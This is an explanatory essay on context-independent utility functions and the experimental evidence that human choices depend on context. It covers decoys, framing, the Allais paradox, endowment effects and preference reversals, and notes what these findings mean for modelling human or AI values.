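# Context-dependent human values, context-independent utility functions, and how to model alien agents

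## What is a context-independent utility function?

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome an agent might bring about, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Economists, decision theorists and AI researchers use utility functions to describe what a person, firm or machine wants. In the standard theory, the number depends only on the outcome, so a slice of cake has the same utility whatever other slices are on the plate. People's rankings, however, often depend on what else is available.

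Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, describe a polite dinner guest, an example from the economist Amartya Sen. The guest likes cake but always takes the second-largest slice on offer. If the host offers a small slice and a medium one, she takes the small one. If the host adds a large slice, she takes the medium one. No utility function that gives each slice a single number, regardless of what else is on offer, can represent both choices, because the first requires u(small) > u(medium) and the second requires u(medium) > u(small).

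Most people would call the guest well-mannered rather than confused, yet the usual mathematical description of what an agent wants can't represent her choices. This matters to anyone who hopes to summarise human values in one function, for instance to train an AI system, and to anyone who uses such a function to predict an agent whose values may be nothing like ours.

### Preference, utility and expected utility

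An agent prefers A to B when it finds A more desirable, or more worth choosing, than B. The *Decision Theory* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats preference as a comparative attitude. An agent is indifferent between A and B when it finds each at least as desirable as the other.

Theorists disagree about what a preference is. "Revealed preference" economists equate it with a disposition to choose, while most philosophers take it to be a judgement that explains the choice. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) wants to predict the behaviour of advanced AI systems and treats preferences as dispositions to choose, which doesn't commit him to any view about a machine's mental states.

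An agent ultimately compares outcomes. An outcome is anything the utility function assigns a value to, from a holiday to a whole history of the world.

The simplest kind of utility function records only the order in which someone ranks outcomes. In the encyclopedia's example, a traveller ranks a holiday in Cardiff above one in Bangkok, and Bangkok above Amsterdam. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and 100, 2 and 1 represent it equally well. Averages of such numbers are meaningless because they depend on which numbers are chosen. A coin flip between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and one between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first looks better. If the top outcome is renumbered from 5 to 10, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, but the second flip now averages 5 and looks better.

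Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used gambles to measure the distances between outcomes. For example, we can offer the traveller either Bangkok for certain or a lottery that sends her to Cardiff if she wins and Amsterdam if she loses. We then raise the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent between the two offers. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up her scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. With u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, u(Bangkok) is therefore 3/4.

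This procedure relies on a rule for valuing gambles. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For a gamble that leads to outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ:

EU = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

The traveller's lottery comes to 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4, the same as Bangkok.

An outcome's utility can differ from its monetary value. Bales introduces the idea with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails, which has an expected monetary value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. Suppose someone offered this bet has only £4 and needs it for the bus home. If she assigns utility 1 to being £10 richer, 0.8 to no change and 0 to being £4 poorer, the bet has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. She turns it down because declining has a utility of 0.8, even though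 the bet would gain her £3 on average.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* distinguishes two uses of the theory. It can be a normative theory of how people should decide or, as classical economists often use it, a descriptive theory of how they do decide. Evidence that people choose otherwise counts directly against the descriptive theory, but it bears on the normative one only with further argument.

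### The four axioms

It is not obvious that an agent should value a gamble at the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A cautious agent might care mostly about the worst case. In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern derived the averaging rule from four axioms about an agent's preferences over lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities.

Under completeness, the agent either prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent between them. But a person may have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more to reach the age of sixty, and having no view is different from being indifferent. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. If preference is defined by choice, the axiom holds automatically, since the person has to pick something.

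Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A common defence of it is the money pump, a series of trades that an agent with circular preferences would accept one by one, even though together they guarantee it a loss.

Continuity requires that if outcome B is worse than A and better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B, as the lottery over Cardiff and Amsterdam was for the traveller. No outcome can therefore be so terrible that the agent would refuse every gamble containing it. The encyclopedia's example is crossing a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a very small chance of death. People would do this, though they tend to resist the conclusion and insist that they would never risk death for $10.

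Independence is the axiom most responsible for the averaging. If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a lottery that gives A with some probability and C otherwise to one that gives B with the same probability and C otherwise, whatever C is. Both lotteries have the same chance of C, so the agent should ignore C and compare A with B.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The proof builds u much as the holiday example did. It assigns 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. Continuity implies that for each outcome x in between, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between x and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The proof sets u(x) equal to that p. Independence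 then implies that the agent is indifferent between any lottery and a version in which each prize is replaced with its matching gamble. This new lottery has only the best and worst outcomes, and its overall chance of the best one equals the expected utility of the original lottery. An agent that satisfies the axioms prefers a larger chance of the best outcome, so it prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

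The function is unique up to scale and zero point. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other function does. Multiplying the traveller's utilities by four and adding one turns 0, 3/4 and 1 into 1, 4 and 5, which leaves Bangkok three quarters of the way from the lowest utility to the highest. Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. An outcome therefore has no absolute utility, and one agent's utilities can't be compared with another's without further assumptions. Two travellers may agree on the ranking and on the chance of 3/4, even if one would love to go to Cardiff and the other only considers it the least bad option.

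The agent also doesn't need to represent any numbers internally. "Maximises expected utility" can mean that a system calculates expected utilities and picks the largest, or only that it chooses as if it did. Bales uses the weaker, as-if claim, which leaves open what happens inside the system.

### Two conditions with one name

Decision theorists use "independence" for two conditions that people regularly confuse. The axiom above concerns mixtures of gambles, in which the agent may end up with C by chance. Independence of irrelevant alternatives concerns menus, which are the sets of options available in a single choice. It holds when adding or removing a third option, which the agent could have picked but didn't, leaves the choice between the other two unchanged.

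An agent can satisfy either condition while breaking the other. The economist Maurice Allais devised the standard counterexample to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom in 1953. In the encyclopedia's version there are a hundred tickets, one of which will win, and two separate choices:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice one, option L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Choice one, option L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
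| Choice two, option L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Choice two, option L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁ because L₂ is certain to pay out. They also prefer L₃ to L₄ because they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the bigger prize. Within each choice, the last column is the same for both options, so the independence axiom implies that it should not affect the preference. Without that column, L₁ is identical to L₃ and L₂ is identical to L₄. The two preferences are therefore inconsistent with maximizing expected utility. If u($0) = 0, preferring L₂ to L₁ requires 0.34·u($2,400) > 0.33·u($2,500), while preferring L₃ to L₄ requires the reverse inequality.

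Allais's preferences need not depend on which options are on the menu. A person with these preferences could have one fixed ranking of all four lotteries, say L₂, L₁, L₃, L₄, and always pick the highest-ranked one available. She would then satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives. The cake guest, by contrast, might always evaluate gambles by expected utility for any given set of slices, but use a different utility function when the large slice is available.

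A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a discussion thread among AI alignment researchers, makes this mix-up. The commenter argues that "independence of irrelevant alternatives" is not a real requirement of coherence, and gives an Allais-type case as the example of violating it. That case is about mixtures, so the argument doesn't apply to menus, whether or not it is right.

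The four axioms constrain a single preference relation, but they do not settle whether the agent uses that same relation for every menu of options. Theorists usually state the ordering requirement as completeness plus transitivity. In the opening chapter of *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), the philosopher Edward McClennen argues that they also presuppose "a quite distinct condition", mostly without saying so, which is that the ordering is context free. Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, equates this condition with independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under this condition, if someone prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to S, a new option T may rank anywhere among them or go unranked, but adding it must not change the order of the other four.

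Menu-independence allows an observer to explain all of an agent's choices with one ranking. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, describe an observer who sees what someone picks from every subset of a set of options and looks for one ordering whose top available option is always the one picked. Such an ordering exists if the agent picks exactly one option from each menu and still picks that option when other options are removed from the menu. The observer can rank x above y if the agent picks x from the pair. This would fail to produce an ordering only if it led to a cycle, with x above y, y above z and z above x. But the agent must pick one option from the menu of all three, and it would then pick the same option from both pairs containing it. In a cycle, each option loses one of its pairs, so there can be no cycle and the pairwise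 choices form a single ranking.

If an agent's preferences between options depend on context, no single ranking of the options fits its choices. Dietrich and List give the smallest possible example, an agent that picks the apple when offered an apple, a banana and a coconut, but picks the banana when offered only the apple and the banana. No preference relation over the three fruits fits both choices.

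### u(x) and u(x, c)

A context-independent utility function u(x) assigns each outcome x one value that holds in every context. "Context" here means everything that surrounds a choice without being part of the outcomes as described, including the menu of options. *Context-Dependent Preferences* (Tversky and Simonson, 1993) describes the standard theory of choice in these terms, with each option having a real value and the decision maker taking the highest-valued option from any set on offer. Context-dependent values need a utility function with a second argument, u(x, c), where c is the context. The cake guest, for example, has u(small, two slices) > u(medium, two slices) but u(medium, three slices) > u(small, three slices).

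The scale and zero point of a utility function are arbitrary, so a function whose values all double in some contexts, or all rise by ten, still counts as context-independent. A function is context-dependent when its ranking of outcomes changes with the context c.

Contexts come in at least four kinds. The first is the menu, as in the cake case. The second is the frame, a way of describing a choice that leaves the outcomes unchanged, as when a doctor gives the same surgical record as a survival rate or as a death rate. The third is the starting point, which is what the agent already has or what will happen if it does nothing. For example, an employee may keep whichever insurance plan is the default. The fourth is the agent's role or task. A lawyer may prefer acquittal when defending a case but conviction when prosecuting a similar one.

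Researchers who study choice do not all define "context" the same way. Simonson and Tversky (1992) use it to mean the set of options, and note that other researchers also include other features of the choice environment. Dean's lecture slides *Choice Set Effects* (2022) distinguish the effects of the set of options from "reference dependence", the effect of the starting point. The distinction is useful because an agent could be affected by one but not the other.

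Dietrich and List classify the phenomena differently, by how the context affects the agent's motives. Sometimes it changes which properties of the options the agent cares about. For example, a shopper may pick different yoghurts from two supermarket displays because only one reminds her of her diet. In other cases, the agent's concerns stay the same but include how an option relates to its context, as when a guest cares whether taking something would be polite. The classical theory excludes both cases. They may still call for different treatment, because the guest would probably stand by her reason if someone pointed it out to her, and the shopper might not.

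### Changing means and changing ends

An agent with a context-independent utility function can still act differently in different situations. The encyclopedia uses a stroll to illustrate the theory of Leonard Savage, who in 1954 extended expected utility to agents that must supply their own probabilities. A walker without an umbrella has a very comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. With an umbrella, her stroll is fairly comfortable either way. If these three outcomes have utilities of 1, 0 and 0.8, and the probability of rain is p, leaving the umbrella behind has an expected utility of 1 − p and taking it has 0.8, so she should take it whenever p is above 0.2. She therefore leaves it at a 10 per cent chance of rain and takes it at 50 per cent, though she ranks the three outcomes the same way in both cases.

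A context-independent agent ranks outcomes the same way in all circumstances, but it can act differently as circumstances change which act serves its ends. It can be courteous to people who are able to help it and curt with those who are not, or take a job in one city and refuse the same job in another. Savage made a version of this fixed ranking an explicit axiom, state neutrality, under which learning the actual state of the world does not alter how the agent ranks outcomes. For example, rain makes a miserable stroll more likely for a walker with no umbrella, but it does not change how good or bad a miserable stroll is.

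A change in how someone pursues a goal can look to an observer exactly like a change in the goal itself. Suppose a traveller would rather wait for a delayed flight than take the night train. The airline then adds a third option, a free hotel room, and she takes the train. She appears to have violated independence of irrelevant alternatives, since an option she did not want has reversed her choice between two others. But the offer of a room is evidence that the flight will not leave tonight. She still wants to get home soon, and the offer has changed only her estimate of how to do that.

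To tell the two apart, an observer has to vary only the context and hold fixed what the agent believes each act will lead to. The cake guest differs from the traveller on this test. She can see all the slices, so she learns nothing about the medium one when a large one arrives. Her ranking of the slices still changes, at least if the outcomes are only slices of cake.

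## How does context change what people choose?

Psychologists and marketing researchers look for context-dependence by offering the same options to similar groups of people and changing one feature of the context. If everyone had a context-independent utility function, the groups would pick each option at about the same rate, with only chance differences between them. If 50 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other pick an option, then at least roughly a tenth of people would have chosen differently in the other context. The real number could be higher, because switches in opposite directions cancel out.

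### Decoys

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, asked 153 business students to choose between products in six categories: cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, film and television sets. Each product had only two attributes. For the beers, students saw the price of a six-pack and an average quality rating out of 100 from a blind taste test. One beer was cheaper and the other was better, so a student could reasonably pick either. The researchers then added a third beer:

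| | Price of a six-pack | Quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| Target | $1.80 | 50 |
| Competitor | $2.60 | 70 |
| Decoy | $1.80 | 40 |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The target dominates the decoy because it costs the same and has a higher rating, while the competitor does not because it costs more. Nobody has a reason to buy the decoy, and students picked decoys only about 2 per cent of the time. Yet adding a decoy raised the target's share by an average of 9.2 percentage points across the six categories. One car's share rose from 44 to 66 per cent.

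Independence of irrelevant alternatives fails here, because an option that almost nobody wants changes the choice between two others. A weaker condition also fails: regularity, under which adding an option can never raise the probability that someone picks one of the original options. Regularity allows for people who choose partly at random, and most statistical models of choice at the time assumed it. The result also contradicted a common belief in marketing that a new product takes most of its customers from the products most like it. The decoy resembled the target, but adding it led more people to choose the target.

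The effect depended on which attribute made the decoy worse than the target. Decoys that matched the target on its strong attribute and fell below it on its weak one, like the beer in the table, raised the target's share by 13 points. A decoy that had the target's quality but cost more ($2.20 with a rating of 50) raised it by only 4 points, which was not statistically significant. The range of ratings on view can explain at most part of this difference. A low-quality decoy stretches that range, which could make the competitor's 20-point lead look smaller. But when Huber and colleagues tried a decoy with a rating of 30, which stretches the range further, it worked no better than the one with a rating of 40.

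Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who can't decide look for a reason they could give for their choice. Someone torn between a cheaper beer and a better one has no decisive argument for either. If a decoy is added that is clearly worse than one of them, she can justify choosing that one by saying it is better than the decoy. In his main experiment, with 372 marketing students, 31 per cent chose the cheaper of two beers when there was no decoy. That rose to 43 per cent when he added a decoy that the cheaper beer dominated, and fell to 19 per cent when he added one that the more expensive beer dominated. He told half the students that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask them to explain themselves. The gap between the two decoy conditions was on average 17 percentage points larger among these students than among the rest, as one would expect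 if the decoy supplies a reason.

### Middle options

If people look for reasons for their choices, being a compromise might be one. Simonson therefore predicted that more people would choose an option when it was the middle one, even if it didn't dominate any other option. Students chose between calculators, mouthwashes, televisions, apartments and calculator batteries. An option's share was on average 17.5 percentage points larger when it was in the middle, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of eleven cases.

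In one experiment, reading about an out-of-stock battery changed which of two available batteries most students chose. One available battery lasted 12 hours and had a 2 per cent chance of corrosion, and the other lasted 14 hours and had a 4 per cent chance. One group also read about an out-of-stock battery that lasted 10 hours and had no corrosion risk, and 66 per cent of them chose the 12-hour battery. Another group instead read about an out-of-stock battery that lasted 16 hours and had a 6 per cent risk, and 60 per cent of them chose the 14-hour battery.

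Simonson printed the full range of values on the market beside each attribute, whatever options a student saw, so the students who saw the 10-hour battery had the same information about the market as those who saw the 16-hour one. This makes it less plausible that the students were learning something from the options, as the stranded traveller learned about her flight when the airline offered her a hotel room. Without the printed range, a shopper who saw a 16-hour battery might infer that 14 hours is nothing special.

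His own explanation fit the compromise effect less well than it fit the decoy results. In a pilot study with 147 students, the compromise effect was stronger among those who expected to justify their choices, but in the larger experiment the difference was only 2.6 points and not significant. A middle option is safe, but it may be awkward to defend because it isn't the best at anything.

### When decoys stop working

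The decoy effect held up well in its first decade. By 1989 researchers had found it with paper towels, job candidates, and gambles that participants then played for money. Some critics suspected that students relied on the decoy because a quality rating of 50 meant little to them. When researchers explained what the ratings meant, the effect shrank but did not go away.

In 2014, marketing researchers raised a more damaging challenge. They found that decoys worked when numbers described both attributes, such as a toaster oven with a durability of 7.2 and an ease of cleaning of 5.5. Decoys typically did not work when people tasted the drinks they were choosing between, or when hotel rooms came with a price and a photograph instead of a price and a quality score. Letting people see even one attribute for themselves usually removed the effect. Other researchers had trouble finding the effect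 unless the target and competitor were almost equally attractive.

The effect's discoverers replied that it occurs only when the chooser is close to indifferent between the target and the competitor, cares about both attributes to a similar degree, and can easily see that the target dominates the decoy. The decoy also can't be too unattractive. A later experiment found the effect with options drawn as points on a scatter plot, so it doesn't require printed numbers, though a scatter plot makes dominance about as easy to see as a table does.

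Both sides may well be right about their own experiments. Decoys can tip a near tie between options described by two scores. Most things people choose in shops, let alone elsewhere, are not described that way. Huber, Payne and Puto also warned in 1982 that dominance would be harder to spot with more options or attributes. The 9-point average is therefore a poor guide to how often irrelevant options sway everyday decisions.

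### Lives saved and lives lost

The best-known demonstration of framing comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, told students in the United States and Canada to imagine a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. A group of 152 chose between these programmes:

- 200 people will be saved.
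- There is a 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved and a 2/3 probability that nobody will be.

The sure programme won, with 72 per cent. A second group of 155 read the same story with different descriptions:

- 400 people will die.
- There is a 1/3 probability that nobody will die and a 2/3 probability that 600 people will.

Now only 22 per cent chose the sure programme. If 200 of 600 people are saved, 400 die, so both groups faced the same pair of programmes. A utility function over the number of survivors can favour either programme, depending on how much the agent dislikes risk, but it has to favour the same one both times. These choices therefore violate the basic requirement on u(x), that an outcome keeps its value in every context. This requirement isn't stated in the four axioms, which assume that an outcome is the same however someone describes it.

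Tversky and Kahneman explained the result with prospect theory, their account of how people evaluate gambles. In this theory, people value gains and losses from a reference point rather than final outcomes, and each extra unit gained or lost matters less than the one before. Suppose, for example, that the value of saving n lives is the square root of n, and the value of losing n lives is minus the square root of n. Saving 200 for certain is worth √200 ≈ 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth 1/3 × √600 ≈ 8.2, so the sure programme looks better. In the other description, losing 400 for certain is worth −20, and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 is worth 2/3 × −24.5 ≈ −16.3, so the gamble looks better. The change in wording reverses the preference because it moves the reference point from "everyone dies" to "nobody dies".

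The full theory adds that losses weigh more than gains of the same size, and that people multiply values by decision weights instead of probabilities. These weights are higher than the probabilities when the probabilities are small, and lower when they are moderate or large.

University faculty and physicians showed the same reversal as the students. The Many Labs project, in which dozens of laboratories ran the same set of classic experiments, replicated the reversal in 2014, though the effect was smaller than in the original.

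### The Allais paradox

Someone could be immune to framing and still have preferences that no utility function fits. In the best-known version of Allais's problem, a person makes two choices:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Choice one | $1 million for certain | 89% chance of $1 million, 10% chance of $5 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Choice two | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

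Most people take A in choice one and B in choice two. Suppose that someone who does this is maximising expected utility, and write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for her utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Her first choice implies:

u₁ > 0.89·u₁ + 0.10·u₅ + 0.01·u₀

Subtracting 0.89·u₁ from both sides gives:

0.11·u₁ > 0.10·u₅ + 0.01·u₀

Her second choice implies:

0.10·u₅ + 0.90·u₀ > 0.11·u₁ + 0.89·u₀

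Subtracting 0.89·u₀ from both sides gives:

0.10·u₅ + 0.01·u₀ > 0.11·u₁

The two results contradict each other whatever numbers we put in, so no u(x) allows her to choose A and then B, even if she is very cautious or the first million matters far more to her than the next four. A u(x) can describe a cautious person who takes A both times or a bold one who takes B both times.

As with the hundred tickets, her choices violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom, not independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the axiom, she should ignore the 89 per cent chance that both options share, which pays $1 million in choice one and nothing in choice two.

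Allais thought the common choices were reasonable. He argued that winning nothing is worse if you could have had a million for certain than if you were probably going to win nothing anyway. If so, the value of "nothing" depends on what else might have happened, which u(x) cannot represent.

Tversky and Kahneman ran a smaller version in which one participant in ten played for real money, with a separate group for each question. The first group chose between a sure $30 and an 80 per cent chance of $45, and 78 per cent took the sure $30. The second group had the same options with each probability divided by four, so they chose between a 25 per cent chance of $30 and a 20 per cent chance of $45. Only 42 per cent chose the $30 option. If the utility of winning nothing is 0, preferring the $30 in the first question requires u($30) > 0.8·u($45), and preferring the $45 in the second requires u($30)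 < 0.8·u($45).

They added a third version, a two-stage game, to separate this effect from framing. Players had a 75 per cent chance of going out in the first stage with nothing, and those who survived got either a sure $30 or an 80 per cent chance of $45. They had to choose between these before the game began. The overall chances were therefore 25 per cent for $30 and 20 per cent for $45, exactly as in the second question. But 74 per cent took the $30, almost as many as when it really was certain. People seem to have ignored the first stage and treated the $30 as guaranteed. Their answers to the first two questions violate the independence axiom. The last two questions differ only in description, so the change in answers between them is a framing effect, like the one with the disease.

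Later studies found that professional traders make the inconsistent pair of choices less often than students do. It's also unclear that certainty is what attracts people, because the certain option in the usual problem is the only one guaranteed to pay something. A recent experiment added gambles that separate these two features. It found that people were avoiding the chance of winning nothing, with no significant preference for certainty beyond that.

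### Mugs, pens and chocolate

In prospect theory, the reference point is often what a person already has, which suggests that people value a thing more just because they own it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler tested this in small classroom markets (*Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, 1990).

Forty-four economics students at Cornell University took part in the first experiment. They began by trading tokens. Each student's card stated how much cash the experimenter would pay them for a token, and the amounts varied from student to student. The students marked the prices at which they would buy or sell, and the experimenter worked out the price at which supply met demand. Over three rounds, the students made 33 trades, exactly as many as theory predicted.

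Then every other student got a university coffee mug, which cost $6 in the campus shop. Seating determined who got a mug, so about half of the students who liked the mugs most would have ended up without one, and about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. In four rounds under the same rules, students made 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer would pay $2.25 to $2.75, and this gap did not narrow with practice. Because the token market had succeeded, confusion about the rules or a habit of haggling is unlikely to explain the gap.

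Franciosi and co-authors (1996) re-examined these experiments and object that comparing sellers with buyers does not control for income effects. An owner is one mug richer than a buyer, and a richer person might ask more for anything. Two of the original experiments address this problem. In one, Kahneman and colleagues added a group of "choosers", who had no mug and stated, for a series of prices, whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Choosers and sellers are in the same financial position, since both will go home with either a mug or some cash. The median seller valued the mug at $7.12, the median chooser at $3.12 and the median buyer at $2.87. The gap between sellers and buyers therefore comes almost entirely from reluctance to give up a mug rather than reluctance to spend money.

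The other experiment, which Jack Knetsch published in 1989, involved no prices. Students in one class each received a mug and could swap it for a bar of Swiss chocolate. Students in a second class received the chocolate and could swap it for a mug, and those in a third chose between the two.

| Starting point | Students | Share who ended up with the mug |
|---|---|---|
| Given a mug | 76 | 89% |
| Given nothing, free choice | 55 | 56% |
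| Given chocolate | 87 | 10% |

In every class, each student went home with either a mug or chocolate. If u(mug) and u(chocolate) didn't depend on what the student started with, about 56 per cent of each class should have left with a mug. The preference ordering itself changes with what the person already has, so again a single u(x) cannot describe the choices.

The size of the effect is less certain than these figures suggest. Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler reported in 2005 that the gap between mug sellers' and buyers' prices disappeared when participants had anonymity, training in the pricing procedure and paid practice rounds. Economists still argue over whether this training removed a misunderstanding or taught people to override a real preference. Either way, the twofold price gap depends heavily on the experimental procedure.

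### Choosing a bet and pricing it

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found in 1971 that people's rankings can also depend on how they are asked to express them. Participants saw pairs of bets with similar expected payoffs, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet, but when they priced each bet separately, they put the higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

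For example, suppose someone chooses a safe bet, with a 90 per cent chance of $10, over a risky bet, with a 20 per cent chance of $50. Asked for the lowest price at which she would sell each, she says $8 for the safe bet and $12 for the risky one. If these prices are honest, she is indifferent between each bet and its price. She surely prefers $12 to $8, so by transitivity she should prefer the risky bet. But she chose the safe one, so her choice and her prices together imply circular preferences.

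We could also say that she has two rankings, each transitive, and uses one for choosing and the other for pricing. If the task counts as the context, she then violates the condition that the same ranking applies in every context. A common explanation is that a question about price draws her attention to the dollar amounts, so she starts from the $50 prize and marks it down too little for the risk.

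This case is a problem for anyone who hopes to discover a person's utility function by asking better questions. Choosing and pricing are the two standard ways to measure how much people want things. If they give opposite rankings, we can't use a third measurement to settle which was right unless we have some reason to trust it more.

### Dividing by the total

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for these effects. One is divisive normalisation, which neuroscientists first used to explain why a visual neuron's response to a spot of light depends on how bright the surroundings are. A neuron can fire only so fast, so it can't have a separate firing rate for every brightness from starlight to midday sun. Dividing each signal by the total input keeps the response within the range of rates the neuron can produce.

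The same may happen with value. Suppose an option has a value V that does not depend on context. The brain's signal for option i is then:

signal for i = Vᵢ / (σ + V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ)

The sum covers all the options present, and σ is a constant that stops the signal from growing too large when the total is small. For simplicity, σ is 0 in this example. If only A, with a value of 60, and B, with a value of 50, are present, their signals are 60/110 ≈ 0.55 and 50/110 ≈ 0.45, a difference of about 0.09. Adding C, with a value of 40, lowers the signals for A and B to 60/150 = 0.40 and 50/150 ≈ 0.33, and the difference shrinks to about 0.07.

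Dividing two numbers by the same total doesn't change their order. But neural signals are noisy, and noise is more likely to reverse a smaller difference. If each signal varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.05, A's signal exceeds B's about 90 per cent of the time when C is absent and about 83 per cent of the time when it is present. C makes the person worse at telling A from B, though she likes each as much as before. Attempts to find this loss of accuracy in people have had mixed results.

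This version of the theory makes choices less reliable, but it can't explain why a decoy would raise the target's share outright. Some modellers therefore apply the division to each attribute separately, which can change how the options rank. Even then, the simplest version makes the wrong prediction for the beers. The decoy is as cheap as the target, so it increases the total for cheapness by at least half, but it adds only 40 to a quality total of 120. The division therefore shrinks differences in price more than differences in quality, so someone who liked the two beers equally should move towards the better one, but students moved towards the cheaper one. A normalisation theory of the decoy effect needs a more complicated rule, such as comparing the options in pairs.

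### Attention that wanders

Decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993, describes a decision as a race between options. The person attends to one attribute at a time, and her attention moves between attributes more or less at random. Each option gains or loses preference depending on whether it does better or worse than average on the current attribute. She picks the first option whose accumulated preference reaches a threshold. When she is in a hurry, the threshold is low, so whatever she noticed first counts for more.

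Options also inhibit one another, and the inhibition is stronger between options that are alike. In symbols, the preference for option i at the next moment is:

Pᵢ(next) = s·Pᵢ(now) + Vᵢ − Σ kᵢⱼ·Pⱼ(now)

Here s sets how much of the earlier preference lasts, Vᵢ is option i's current advantage over the average, and kᵢⱼ is the strength of inhibition between i and another option j.

This creates a decoy effect in the beer example. On the five-point scales that Huber and colleagues used to design their products, the target scores 5 for price and 3 for quality, the competitor 3 and 5, and the decoy 5 and 2. Suppose the person thinks about price for one moment and quality for the next, with no decay or inhibition until she has considered both.

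| | Advantage on price | Advantage on quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | +0.67 | −0.33 | +0.33 |
| Competitor | −1.33 | +1.67 | +0.33 |
| Decoy | +0.67 | −1.33 | −0.67 |

The target and competitor are tied, and preference for the decoy is below zero. Inhibition breaks the tie by subtracting a share of each option's preference from the preferences for similar options. A positive preference therefore lowers them, but the decoy's negative preference raises them. If the link between target and decoy is 0.3, the target gains 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.2. The competitor is too unlike the decoy to gain much, so the target moves ahead.

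The same equations, with the same settings, also produce the compromise effect and the ordinary case in which a new product takes customers from a similar one. The last case happens because a buyer's attention shifts between quality and price. An Audi and a BMW both look good when she thinks about quality, so she favors each of them only some of that time, but she favors a cheap Ford whenever she thinks about price.

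If the theory is right, decoy and compromise effects should grow as people think for longer, because inhibition takes time to build up. A rival explanation is that people use a quick rule of thumb when three options are too many to weigh, in which case the effects should grow under time pressure. Experiments favour the first prediction. Simonson likewise found that people who chose the dominating or middle option had deliberated for longer and with more difficulty. These results suggest that context also sways people who are paying attention.

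In this model, the person's evaluation of each attribute can stay fixed when the set of options changes. She forms her ranking by comparing the options, and the comparison process depends on which options are in the set. If people work like this, they may have no complete ranking in their heads for an experimenter to uncover.

### Which rankings move easily

The effect of context in these experiments ranges from no change to a change in almost everyone's choice. Starting people with chocolate instead of a mug lowered the share who went home with a mug by 79 percentage points. Changing the wording of the disease problem shifted choices by 50 points, and adding a decoy shifted them by 9 on average.

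The effect of decoys varied widely around the average. Decoys raised the target's share by 16 percentage points for television sets and 13 for cars, but by only 4 for film and 2 for lotteries, where half of the decoys lowered it. One decoy raised the share of the less popular of two televisions from 25 per cent to 62 per cent, which is evidence against the idea that decoys only affect choices between nearly tied options. However, that group had fewer than 40 students, and one result out of 24 may be due to chance.

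When Huber and colleagues brought 93 of the students back two weeks later and removed the decoys, 78 per cent of the choices stayed the same, though some students may have remembered their earlier answers. Leaving aside the few who had picked a decoy, 69 of the 109 reversals fitted the decoy effect and 40 went the other way. So a good part of what looks like context-dependence in an individual is people changing their minds for no reason the experimenter can identify.

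Context hardly changes some rankings. Nobody in the token market valued a token much more for owning it, because it was worth a stated amount of cash. People also rarely choose an option that they can see is worse in every respect, but Tversky and Kahneman showed that they may choose one when this is harder to see. They asked 150 people to make two choices at once. The first was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 per cent chance of $1,000. The second was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $1,000. The sure gain with the risky loss was the most popular combination, chosen by 73 per cent. Only 3 per cent chose the risky gain with the sure loss, which is the better combination.

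The popular combination adds up to a 25 per cent chance of winning $240 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $760. The unpopular one adds up to a 25 per cent chance of winning $250 and a 75 per cent chance of losing $750, so it is $10 better whatever happens. When the researchers showed 86 other people the combinations already added up, all 86 chose the better one.

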